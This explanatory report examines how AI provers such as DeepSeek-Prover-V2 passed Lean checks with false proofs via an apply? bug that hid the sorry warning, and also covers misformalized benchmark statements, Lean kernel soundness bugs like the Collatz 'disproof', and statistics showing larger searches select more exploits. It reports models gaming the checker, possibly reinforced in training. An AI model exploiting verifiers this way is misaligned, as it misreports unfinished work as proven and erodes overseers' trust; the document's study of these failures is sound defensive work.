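A *cardinal* is the size of a set, which may be infinite, and `toNat` turns a cardinal into an ordinary whole number. The two steps with equals signs therefore only convert numbers to cardinals and back. The inequality in the middle is the theorem itself, and the model justifies it only with `apply?`.

The proof never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal, and without that condition the claim is false. For example, a 2 × 2 table filled with 1s has n = 2 and a = b = 2, so ab is 4, which is greater than n.

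An unfinished `apply?` would normally have triggered the `sorry` warning. The pointless detour through cardinals stopped the warning from appearing.

### How the error message disappeared

The mechanism took Lean users about a day and a half to pin down, after several wrong guesses. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, posted a short example, which Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, simplified to three lines that appear to prove `False`, a statement that by definition has no proof:

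```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

To avoid paradoxes like the set of all sets, Lean sorts its types into numbered levels called *universes*. The second line mentions a type without giving its level. Cardinals also come in levels, so `Cardinal.toNat` can have the same effect. Zhu then traced the cause through Lean's source code. In Lean 4.9, the version DeepSeek used, this is what happened:

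1. Lean invented a variable for the missing universe level.
2. `apply?` found no way to finish the proof and filled the gap with a *synthetic* placeholder. Lean uses this kind after an error so that it can continue with the rest of the file. Any code that creates one should report an error first, but `apply?` didn't.
3. At the end of the script, Lean found that the invented variable occurred in the proof but not in the theorem's statement. Lean doesn't allow this, so it raised an error.
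4. The error message quoted an expression that contained the synthetic placeholder. Lean hides such messages, on the assumption that the user has already seen the error behind them. This time there was no earlier error to see.
5. The hidden error still stopped the process. Lean didn't send the proof to the kernel, didn't record the theorem, and didn't reach the step that would have printed the `sorry` warning.

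The trick needs both parts. With `apply?` alone, the `sorry` warning appears. With an ordinary `sorry` in place of `apply?`, the universe error appears.

Lean's developers had unknowingly closed this route in version 4.13, when they moved the universe check to a later step. Zhu found a variant that still worked in the current version, which the developers fixed within days.

### What each check showed

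DeepSeek's pipeline apparently judged proofs by Lean's messages. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous model, said in Jiang's thread that its checking script relied on warnings and that the new model should be using the same one. Ren and colleagues confirm that they kept the old testing environment. More careful users might have missed the problem too:

| Check | What it examines | Result for the false proof in Lean 4.9 |
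|---|---|---|
| Code editor (VS Code) | Lean's messages | No errors or warnings |
| `lake build`, the standard build command | Whether the file compiles | Success |
| lean4checker | Recorded theorems, which it sends through the kernel again | Success |
| `#print axioms` | The axioms behind a named theorem | Error: no theorem of that name |
| SafeVerify and a homework autograder | Whether the file contains the required theorem | Failure: theorem not found |

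lean4checker is the odd one. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, calls it the gold standard, and it does guard against proofs that enter the environment without a proper kernel check. But it goes through the theorems that Lean has recorded, and here there was nothing to go through. The last two tools in the table start from the theorem that ought to be there. Rob Lewis had built the autograder to mark students' homework.

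`#print axioms` would have caught this case by accident, since it is meant to reveal a `sorry`, not a missing theorem. The command also had a bug. While investigating, Zhu found a different false theorem for which Lean 4.19 reported no axioms. Lean did print an error message for that theorem, so a pipeline that checked both the messages and the axioms would have caught both bugs.

### Whose bug was it?

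A *soundness bug* lets the kernel accept a proof of something false. One such proof could be used to prove anything, because every statement follows from `False`. Morrison argued that the missing-theorem bug was not a soundness bug. When the next line of the file tried to use `f`, Lean reported that no such theorem existed. Morrison called the problem a bad user-interface bug, since Lean had seemed to accept a text that proved `False`.

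Morrison also thought an AI pipeline should be responsible for checking that the theorem it claims to have proved is in the environment. A Lean user can redefine the word `theorem` so that it does nothing, and Lean will then accept a file full of false claims without recording any of them. Patrick Massot, another participant in the discussion, likewise thought the main fault was DeepSeek's failure to check that the kernel had accepted its proofs.

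Rute first called the case a soundness bug, then withdrew the term, but he didn't accept that DeepSeek was entirely at fault. He argued that there was no agreed way to check a proof written by someone else's program, and that Lean needed a robust, easy-to-use grading tool. Zhu thought `apply?` shouldn't close a goal that it couldn't prove. Massot objected to making Lean less pleasant for people for the sake of AI agents, but Zhu believed the change would help people too.

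Morrison is right that one extra command would have exposed every known false proof, but it is much less clear that a conscientious team would have known which one to run. If DeepSeek had run the build and then lean4checker, it would have seen no sign of a problem. A newer version of Lean would also have helped, but upgrading can break proofs for unrelated reasons. When one user reran the released miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.19, 73 failed, mostly because library theorems had been renamed.

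### Which scores changed

DeepSeek had released 439 miniF2F proofs, 217 from the test half and 222 from the validation half. Users checked them with `#print axioms` and SafeVerify and found one false proof, which was supposed to show that n non-negative numbers with a product of 1 have a sum of at least n. Another proof looked doubtful until someone tried it on a computer with more memory. The false proof belonged to the validation half, so removing it lowers the validation score from 91.0% to 90.6% and leaves the headline test score of 88.9% unchanged.

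The 49 PutnamBench proofs weren't public, and doubts about them spread. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, as saying that discussion among Lean users suggested the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". That was a fair description of the two proofs in the appendix, but those came from the small model. DeepSeek sent the large model's 49 proofs to George Tsoukalas, who runs the PutnamBench leaderboard, and on 3 June he reported that all of them had passed SafeVerify.

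The official score still dropped to 47 of 657, for an unrelated reason. Tsoukalas had found mistakes in two of the formal statements that made the problems much too easy. The later paper *Goedel-Prover-V2* cites the corrected score of 47 as the record that its own model beat.

In the chat, nobody on the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 team explained the bug. Xin, who had left before the project's final stage, passed on what he could. DeepSeek revised its paper in July. According to a summary in Jiang's thread, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the 7-billion-parameter model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems, and adds that the behaviour was noticeably absent from the large model's output. DeepSeek also removed the false miniF2F proof from its release and lowered the corresponding entry in its results. The summary doesn't include the exact number of PutnamBench problems affected,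 so it is unclear how much of the original combined total of 62 was real.

### Did the search discover the trick?

Zhu at first thought `apply?` and the universe error had appeared together by coincidence, but he changed his mind when he saw that `Cardinal.toNat` triggers the error. Cardinals have no mathematical use in the problem about the table of 1s and −1s, but they do hide the placeholder. Ren and colleagues had noticed that the small model often used cardinal functions. The false miniF2F proof caused the same universe error by mentioning an unspecified type directly. Xin had never seen `apply?` in the previous model's proofs.

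The small model's scores also look odd in hindsight. It solved 23 PutnamBench problems when it wrote proofs directly, but only 11 when it reasoned at length first. Reasoning first raised the large model's score from 16 to 49, and it helped both models on a benchmark of textbook problems. If all 13 of the small model's extra solutions were false, its score without reasoning would fall to 10, close to its score of 11 with reasoning. This fits Zhu's suspicion that every proof with `Cardinal.toNat` was false, but doesn't prove it.

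The model could have first found the bug by accident. The other proof in the appendix is about counting pairs of polynomials and appears to exploit the same bug, although Zhu couldn't reproduce it as printed because its indentation is wrong. Cardinals are a natural tool for counting, so a model could try them in a real attempt at the proof, get stuck and write `apply?`. Once such a proof had passed during expert iteration, it would have become a training example, and later versions of the model would have been more likely to write others like it.

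The false miniF2F proof may have been one of those examples. It may well have come from a 7-billion-parameter prover rather than the large model. Ren and colleagues credit 220 of the 222 validation proofs, including this one, to an earlier stage of training, in which DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, split problems into smaller steps and the smaller prover filled them in. One participant in the thread had inferred that the large model wrote the proof, because DeepSeek's table lists the problem among those the large model solved.

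The heading in DeepSeek's paper attributes the trick to reinforcement learning, which may be the wrong training stage. According to Ren and colleagues, reinforcement learning trained the mode that reasons first, while expert iteration trained the direct mode, in which the trick appeared. Both stages favoured whatever the checking script accepted, so either could have spread the trick.

Rute wondered in Jiang's thread why the model hadn't used the trick far more, given that it can "prove" anything. Some rough arithmetic shows how rare it must have been. If one candidate in a thousand had used it successfully on every problem, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts would have been

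1 − (1 − 0.001)^1024 ≈ 64%

and the small model would have "solved" more than 400 of the 649 problems. It solved 23. Even if all 23 were false, a uniform rate would have been only about 1 in 28,000. At that rate, 32 attempts per problem would produce less than one false success on the whole benchmark, and 1,024 would produce all 23. The trick may instead have been common on a few problems and absent from the rest, which would fit the small model's use of cardinals on problems about finite sets.

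So training probably made the trick more common, and heavy sampling gave even a rare trick many chances to succeed. We can't tell from the published results how much each contributed, because DeepSeek reported which problems were solved but not how many of the candidates for each one used `apply?`.

### An audit of the released proofs

In 2026, *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, checked 635 miniF2F proofs that developers had released, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B, using the version of Lean's mathematical library that each model had been built for. None contained a `sorry`. All 438 DeepSeek proofs also met the stricter standard of relying only on the usual axioms. Eleven of the Kimina proofs didn't, because they used `native_decide`, a tactic that accepts the result of compiled code instead of having the kernel check the calculation.

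The audit is good evidence that the surviving miniF2F proofs are complete, but weak evidence of how often DeepSeek's search produced false ones. The original release had 439 proofs, so the 438 audited are probably those left after DeepSeek removed the false one. The audit also didn't cover the small model's PutnamBench proofs, where the trick was most common.

Yang and colleagues had no proofs to audit for a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2. They found that its "released proofs" for miniF2F were the benchmark's problem statements, each with `sorry` in place of a proof. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the model's reported score of about 90% from the release, though the score may still be correct.

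Yang and colleagues also used a language-based similarity score to compare DeepSeek's miniF2F test problems with their formal statements. The score flagged 15.2% of the pairs as mismatched.

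## Wrong statements and checker bugs in machine-checked proofs

A similarity score like the one that flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's test problems is a reason to compare two statements, but it can't show that they differ. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, that such scores may save reviewers time but don't establish that a formal statement means the same as the original. Lean's proof kernel checks only the proof, so a search can return a complete, valid proof of the wrong theorem. The kernel can also have bugs, and in July 2026 one caused it to accept a "disproof" of a famous open conjecture.

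### An exponent that rounds down to zero

The miniF2F problem mathd_algebra_275 gives the equation (⁴√11)^(3x−3) = 1/5 and asks for the value of (⁴√11)^(6x+2). Write r for the fourth root of 11. Since 6x + 2 = 2(3x − 3) + 8,

r^(6x+2) = (r^(3x−3))² × r⁸ = (1/5)² × 11² = 121/25

The Lean version supplies the first equation as a hypothesis, h, and asks for a proof of the answer:

```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
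    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25
```

The mistake is in the exponent 1 / 4. Nothing marks 1 and 4 as real numbers, so Lean treats them as natural numbers. Division of natural numbers drops the remainder, so the exponent is 0. Since 11⁰ is 1, and every power of 1 is 1, the hypothesis reduces to 1 = 1/5. Anything follows from a false hypothesis, so the theorem is true in Lean for a reason unrelated to the problem.

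Thomas Zhu, who had traced the `apply?` bug, reported this the same day in the chat thread Rute's *ProverBench* (2025). DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved the problem by deriving a contradiction from the hypothesis `h`, while Kimina-Prover had not solved it. The single simplification command `norm_num at h` completes the proof.

Zhu suspected that reinforcement learning had taught DeepSeek's model to recognise and exploit faulty formalizations. This problem is weak evidence for that. With the exponent at zero, the conclusion is false too, because it reduces to 1 = 121/25. Any proof must therefore use the contradiction, so any prover that solved the problem would look as if it had exploited the error. A prover could also find the contradiction without looking for it, because simplifying a hypothesis is a normal first step in algebra.

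Unlike the theorems that Lean never recorded, this one passes every check on the proof itself, which has no gaps and needs no extra axioms. The problem is one of 244 in the test half of miniF2F, so solving it adds 0.4 percentage points to a score. Harmonic, an AI company that maintains its own copy of the benchmark, had already corrected the exponent. The Kimina team's copy still had the error until Zhu sent them a correction, although a member of the team had thought it included all of Harmonic's fixes.

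### Contradictory axioms and impossible problems

Zhu's report came up in a discussion of ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek had released with its new prover. Readers found mistakes in the problem set within hours. Alex Meiburg estimated that about a third of the problems used the command `axiom`, which adds an assumption without proof.

One of these problems concerns a linear function T that maps a pair of integers to an integer, with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The task is to show that T(x, y) = 3x − 5y. The Lean version introduces T as a variable and states the two given values as axioms. In Lean, the first axiom then means that every such linear function maps (1, 0) to 3. The function that always returns 0 is linear, so the axiom implies 0 = 3. Eric Wieser, another participant, used this to prove `False` in one line.

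Rute warned that DeepSeek's model might have "solved" some of these problems by using contradictions in them, but nobody in the thread counted how many. Some of the axioms are harmless, since they only let part (b) of a problem use the result of part (a). An evaluator can't just reject proofs that use unusual axioms, because the benchmark supplies these axioms and a legitimate proof would need them too.

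Other mistakes make a problem impossible to solve. One ProverBench theorem gives the remainder when a certain product is divided by a prime p, with one value for primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 and zero for all other primes. The second case wrongly includes p = 2, for which the product is 1 and the remainder is 1. The theorem is therefore false, and a search can prove it only by exploiting a bug in the checker.

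Benchmark errors can lower a prover's score as well as raise it. Lean's conventions can also make a problem harder without making it false. Division by zero gives zero in Lean, so a proof about an equation with fractions may have to cover zero denominators, which a student would rule out at once.

### An audit of five benchmarks

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers for such errors on miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench, covering 13 variants and about 10,000 problem statements. The checkers produced 4,833 findings.

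Most of these are warnings. A checker flags a division, for example, unless Lean can prove automatically that the denominator isn't zero. The statement may still be correct, because the guarantee that the denominator isn't zero can be present in a form the checker doesn't recognise. For 398 findings (the paper gives 399 in one place), the checkers mechanically confirmed a problem, such as a counterexample, hypotheses that can't all be true, or an unsound axiom.

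Dividing 398 by 10,000 gives about 4%, which isn't an error rate for the benchmarks because the same fault can count several times. The original five contain 6,844 problems, so roughly a third of the statements are repeats from copies and translations. The checkers also can't detect when a consistent, provable statement differs from the one its author intended. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected some of the statements and scored provers again, they found that the faults had raised some scores and lowered others.

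People can misjudge statements too. One of the paper's own examples is an exercise about a linear map on a finite-dimensional space V, which asks for a subspace U that meets the map's null space only at zero and has the same image as V. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", a condition the paper calls necessary. The Lean statement is still true, because the claim holds in any dimension given the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematical library uses freely. Every subspace then has a complement, and a complement of the null space will do for U.

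### Misread problems in research

Misstatements are easier to miss in research problems than in benchmarks, where someone usually knows the right answer. Google DeepMind ran its AI on a large set of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on a system that translates research proofs into Lean, reports that of the 200 candidate solutions reviewers marked correct or incorrect, only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct".

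The paper adds that a complete Lean proof closes this gap, which is only partly true. Lean would expose a mistake in the argument, but if the model has misread the problem, a faithful translation of its work will be a valid proof of the wrong statement. *LeanMarathon* doesn't break down the other 187 solutions, so its figure can't be used as a count of misstatements.

The main example in *LeanMarathon* is an irrationality problem of Erdős and Ronald Graham that Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, had solved on its own. The *LeanMarathon* system received the paper containing the proof and a separate file with the statements to prove, a sensible precaution that left it less room to substitute an easier theorem. It needed 8,513 lines of Lean for this problem, and it proved all seven target theorems across two papers. A mathematician who trusts the checker only has to read the target statement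 and the definitions behind it.

People who write the target statements can still get them wrong. Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems in Lean, encourages contributors to fix its misformalized statements, according to Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*. These problems have no known proofs to test the statements against, so a surprisingly short proof may be the first sign of a mistake.

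### The Collatz "disproof"

In the cases described so far, the kernel correctly accepted the proof, but in July 2026 it accepted one that it should have rejected.

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey had written in another language, Rust.

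On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released the corrected version the same day.

The bug was in how the kernel handles *nested types*. A Lean user defines a type by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a tree might be a node that holds a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because the new type, Tree, appears inside another type, List. The kernel temporarily replaces "list of trees" with a special-purpose type, checks the definition in that form, and translates the result back.

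This went wrong when the outer type had a *phantom parameter*, which its values never use. Suppose Box A n holds one item of type A, and n is a number used only as a label. If the definition of Tree uses Box Tree n, the kernel's special-purpose type is a box that holds one tree. Nothing in that box depends on n, so the special-purpose type omits it, and the kernel never checks that n is a number. Someone could put a meaningless expression in its place, and the finished definition would still contain it. The rest of the kernel relies on definitions having passed their checks, and the disproof derived a contradiction from one that hadn't.

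Lean's ordinary front end does check the label, so nobody could trigger the bug by writing such a definition in normal source code. The disproof had to use a *metaprogram*, code that runs inside Lean, to pass the definition directly to the kernel.

nanoda checked the label too, but it had an unrelated bug. Some Lean expressions extract one field of a structure, such as the second half of a pair, and each of these names the type of structure it applies to. The old nanoda didn't verify that name. The disproof put a faulty expression of this kind in the position that Lean's kernel never checked, so it got past both programs. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it about a week before the Lean bug became known.

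### Was Kumar looking for a bug?

The disproof deliberately combined a flaw in one checker with a flaw in another. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), credit Kumar with discovering the kernel bug and demonstrating the combination. He apparently published the disproof jokingly, as part of launching his company. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that Kumar helped create and whose own correctness has been formally proved. Reviewers of the disproof, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating.

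It is less clear how Kumar and the model first came across the kernel bug, and whether he had asked for one. He believes it was a coincidence that the bug appeared so soon after the nanoda report, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had just become strong enough to find this kind of bug, which would also explain the timing.

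### What Comparator adds

Lean runs code while it reads a file. A file can define new syntax, write to the disk or change what the word `theorem` does, so a candidate that comes as a Lean file can interfere with the program that is supposed to check it. Comparator, a tool from the Lean community, keeps the two apart:

1. A trusted person writes a challenge file that contains the theorem's statement without a proof.
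2. Comparator builds the candidate's file in a sandbox, an isolated environment.
3. It exports the definitions and proofs from the sandbox as plain data, which can't run any code.
4. It compares the exported theorem with the challenge and checks the proof, allowing only a conservative set of axioms.

The last step excludes `native_decide`, the tactic that trusts compiled code. Comparator starts from the expected theorem, so it should also reject a file in which Lean never recorded that theorem. However, Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the `apply?` bug among the problems Comparator doesn't address.

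With the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug that a malicious metaprogram could use to prove `False`, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. The separation kept Comparator users safe, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). But the Collatz bug got past Comparator because the faulty definition was in the exported data.

Comparator also can't check whether the challenge itself is right. If the challenge file contained the faulty version of mathd_algebra_275, Comparator would accept the proof from 1 = 1/5.

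### What a second kernel adds

A second kernel helps with bugs that remain after the export. Developers fixed several of these bugs in the summer of 2026. The table draws on the release notes already mentioned and two later sets, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

| Fixed in 2026 | Fault in the official checker | Protection from other tools |
|---|---|---|
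| 22 July | Stray variables allowed in some definitions | Comparator users not affected |
| 28 July | Phantom parameters not checked | Got past Comparator; an up-to-date nanoda catches it |
| 10 August | Some types not recognised as possible propositions | Got past Comparator; a second kernel such as nanoda protects |
| 14 September | Answers depended on the order of earlier questions | nanoda rejected both known exploits |
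| 14 September | Data could be extracted from a proof | nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 14 September | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Kernels not built on Lean's runtime not affected |

The fifth row is the most awkward for anyone who relies on a second kernel, because the same exploit worked on both Lean's kernel and nanoda. The Collatz disproof needed a different bug in each. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it must stop people from extracting data from a proof. If one proof carried the number 0 and another the number 1, their equality would give 0 = 1. Lean's kernel skipped this safeguard when it couldn't determine whether an expression was a proposition, and nanoda had the same weakness.

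Kernels can also share bugs because they share code. The Collatz bug affected lean4lean, another checker, because its code for handling type definitions was translated from the official kernel. But the developers believe lean4lean doesn't have the bug in the fifth row, so checking with a third kernel can help when a second one fails.

Independent kernels are practical even for large collections of proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* reports that kiota, written from scratch in Rust, checked Lean's mathematical library Mathlib in 36.8 minutes. However, kiota did not accept a test it should have accepted, called navier-stokes-euler. An evaluator that requires several kernels to agree will therefore sometimes reject a valid proof.

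On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean but no conventional explanation. According to *Riemann puzzle* in Business Standard, the Lean Focused Research Organisation, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative checked the statement, ran independent kernels on the proof and expressed confidence in it. Mathematicians still have no readable version of the argument to examine, so much depends on these checks.

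Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that such cross-checking is useful because a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. That is reasonable for accidental errors but less reassuring for a proof built to get past both kernels, as Kumar's disproof did. Nothing in the reports suggests that Alpöge's proof does this.

### What bug hunts can and cannot measure

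Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three of the September bugs with the company's internal models. The release notes describe this as adversarial testing. In 2026, a similar search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven false proofs in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly known as Coq.

A bug hunt can also expose a weakness outside the kernel. On 9 September, the security company Trail of Bits showed a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The company's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the problem to a function that cuts strings into pieces. Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. According to the Lean Language Reference, the function behaved differently when run than its definition in Lean's logic specified. A proof that relies on running code can turn such a mismatch into a contradiction.

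These results show that current models can find bugs that Lean's developers had missed, but not how often an ordinary proof search would return a false proof. A search for proofs of `False` discards everything else, and the number it finds depends on how long it runs and how many bugs exist. Estimating the rate per candidate proof would require running provers on normal problems and checking how many of the accepted proofs are false.

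The rate for kernel bugs may be low, because the September bugs need a deliberately constructed input and don't affect people who check only their own code. The `apply?` trick, by contrast, used a common tactic that a prover might try in an honest attempt. A search that rewards accepted proofs could still reinforce a kernel exploit if a model ever produced one. It is also unclear from the outside whether OpenAI's models found every bug during deliberate tests or came across some while optimizing for reward in training.

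### A bet on the next false proof

Two specialists have bet $256 on whether a false proof will fool Lean experts. A formal-methods researcher who also works in cybersecurity bet that it will. His opponent writes and reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative.

The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it on the community's chat server, and nobody finds the flaw for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a subtle misstatement or a bug in Lean. Kumar's disproof would not have met the last condition, because reviewers found the flaw too quickly.

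Both men expect that models will cheat and that more soundness bugs will be found. The researcher argues that AI companies will train models heavily on Lean because it checks proofs automatically, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. He also thinks people will struggle to spot a clever exploit by reading the code.

The Lean programmer is relying on tools that experts can use once they become suspicious. They can load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean without running any of the proof's code, then inspect it in many ways. In the Collatz case, writing the faulty definition as ordinary source code produced an error. He thinks an exploit in a short proof would be easy to find, but he worries about one hidden in a very long proof, since models can write millions of lines. He says he has thought less about misstatements in the trusted challenge file, which these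 tools wouldn't reveal.

We would learn little from even a clear result about proofs that no expert reads, and experts don't read most of the candidates that a large search accepts. The bet also leaves out false proofs that nobody catches, because the researcher can win only after someone finds the flaw.

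## Why more search finds more loopholes

The searches described so far range from Sakana's 40 kernels per task to DeepSeek's 8,192 proofs per problem. For independent draws on a single task, the share of false results doesn't grow with the size of the search. Scale affects this share when a search covers tasks of unequal difficulty, keeps only the highest score, or shows the model its earlier results.

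### What stays the same

Suppose each draw has probability p of being correct and accepted, and probability q of being wrong and accepted. The second number is the per-candidate rate. After N draws, the search can expect Np correct acceptances and Nq false ones, so the false share is

Nq / (Np + Nq) = q / (p + q)

and N cancels out. The same fraction is the chance that a first-pass search returns a wrong candidate, if it returns one at all.

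Papers more often report the shares of correct and wrong candidates that an evaluator accepts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) multiplies the first share by the model's accuracy to get p, and the second by the model's error rate to get q. If a model is right 30% of the time, and the tests accept 90% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, then p is 0.27, q is 0.035 and the false share is 11%, however many programs the search draws.

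### Hard tasks remain

Now take 100 tasks. On 80 of them p is 0.5, on the other 20 it is 0.0001, and q is 0.001 on all of them. The search draws up to N candidates for each task and accepts the first that passes. On average it returns:

| Draws per task | Correct results | False results | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 0.1 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 79.8 | 0.4 | 0.45% |
| 100 | 80.0 | 2.1 | 2.5% |
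| 1,000 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 13% |
| No limit | 81.7 | 18.3 | 18% |

On an easy task, about half of all draws pass, so ten draws nearly always include a pass, and only 0.2% of accepted results are wrong. On a hard task, about one draw in 900 passes, and 91% of those passes are false. Going from 10 draws to 1,000 therefore adds 1.3 correct results and 11.9 false ones. The false share on each task stays the same, but nearly all the added acceptances come from hard tasks.

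Write s for the chance p + q that a draw on a given task passes. The task is still open at draw k with probability (1 − s)^(k−1), so the share of wrong results among those accepted at draw k is

w(k) = Σ (1 − s)^(k−1) × q / Σ (1 − s)^(k−1) × s

where both sums run over the tasks. The factor (1 − s)^(k−1) shrinks quickly for easy tasks and slowly for hard ones, so the hard tasks come to dominate both sums.

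This is why the false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts in the HumanEval experiment. In the model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, the tests reject 9.75% of attempts on easy tasks and 65.25% on hard ones. Easy tasks therefore make up 58% of all tasks at the start, but 17% of those without an accepted solution after one attempt and 3% after two. As the remaining tasks become mostly hard ones, the share of newly accepted solutions that are wrong approaches 63%, the rate for hard tasks.

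Real benchmarks have this mixture of difficulties. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Iyengar measured only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model may not help much, since Llama and Google's Gemma-7B tend to struggle with the same problems (their solve rates on individual problems have a correlation of 0.80).

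A p of 0.0001 is also plausible. Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of the small model Gemma-2B on CodeContests from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. Many of the extra problems must be ones that the model solves only once in thousands of attempts. If the tests for such a problem wrongly accepted even one program in a thousand, they would accept more incorrect programs than correct ones.

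Harder tasks therefore need a stricter evaluator. To bring the false share on the 20 hard tasks below 1%, q would have to fall from 0.001 to about 0.000001. The false share need not rise if the hard tasks happen to have the best tests, because the rise depends on whether q/p is higher on the tasks that stay open longest.

An imperfect evaluator does little harm when a search draws few candidates. Iyengar proves that, with N draws, such an evaluator lowers the chance of a correct result by at most N times the average share of wrong candidates that it accepts. If that share is 0.1%, the reduction is at most one percentage point with ten draws. At 1,000 draws the limit is 100 points, so the proof no longer guarantees any chance of a correct result.

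### Picking the maximum

Even on a single task, a search that ranks its candidates is more likely to pick a fake winner as it tries more of them. Suppose that honest kernels run at between 1 and 2 times PyTorch's speed, with every speed in that range equally likely, and that one candidate in 1,000 exploits the harness and appears to run 150 times faster. If any of the N candidates is an exploit, an exploit wins, so the winner is fake with probability 1 − 0.999^N. The last column below counts a fake kernel as 0 because it doesn't do the work.

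| Candidates | Chance the winner is fake | Average reported speedup | Average real speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.65 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.4 | 1.89 |
| 22 | 2.2% | 5.2 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 16 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 96 | 0.74 |

The real speedup peaks at about 22 candidates. By then the best legitimate kernel averages a speedup of 1.96, so more candidates can hardly improve it, but each one still has the same 0.1% chance of being an exploit. The reported speedup keeps climbing, so someone who sees only that number has no reason to stop.

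The same arithmetic shows why the meaning of Sakana's phrase "a small percentage of cases" matters. With 40 kernels per task and independent draws, if one kernel in 1,000 had been fake, about 4% of the 250 tasks (10 tasks) would have had a fake winner. If one in 100 had been fake, 33% of the tasks (83 tasks) would have had one. Sakana's draws were not independent, so these figures are only rough guides.

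Reporting the largest speedup on the whole benchmark adds another round of selection, because that speedup is the highest among all 10,000 kernels. If one kernel in 1,000 were fake, the record would almost certainly be false, even though the winning kernel would be genuine on 96% of the tasks.

Iyengar proves a more general result for a search that sorts scores into bins and picks a candidate from the highest occupied bin. As N grows, the chance that the winner is correct approaches the share of correct candidates in the highest bin that the model can reach. In the kernel example that share is zero, so the chance approaches zero even though 99.9% of all candidates are honest.

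### The optimizer's curse

Even without an exploit, the option with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose estimate is too high. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose that every kernel runs at exactly PyTorch's speed, and that random timing errors have a standard deviation of 5%. The best of 10 kernels will appear about 8% faster than PyTorch, the best of 100 about 13% faster, and the best of 1,000 about 16% faster. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most.

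This kind of error is fairly benign. The winning kernel is no worse than the others, and timing it again would remove most of the illusion. If the kernels do differ, picking the highest score still helps. For normally distributed quality and independent, normally distributed noise, the expected real advantage of a candidate is

measured advantage × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

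If quality and noise vary equally, half of any measured advantage is real. Candidates with higher scores are therefore better on average, so a larger search finds better candidates, though their scores overstate how good they are.

That reasoning fails for the 150-fold kernel, because its score is entirely error. A loophole puts a few worthless candidates far above all the legitimate ones, so a higher score at the top of the ranking no longer indicates quality.

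### Over-optimizing a learned score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens between these extremes. It studied *reward models*, which learn from comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judge and labelled the training data for smaller reward models. Best-of-N then selected the answers that a smaller model scored highest. As N increased, the large model's score for the selected answers first rose and then fell.

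To measure how strongly the search selects, Gao and colleagues used the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's ordinary output. For best-of-N it is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula can be derived in a few steps:

1. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the fraction of the model's ordinary answers that it outscores. For an ordinary answer, every rank is equally likely.
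2. The best of N answers has a rank below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. The winner's rank therefore has density N × u^(N−1).
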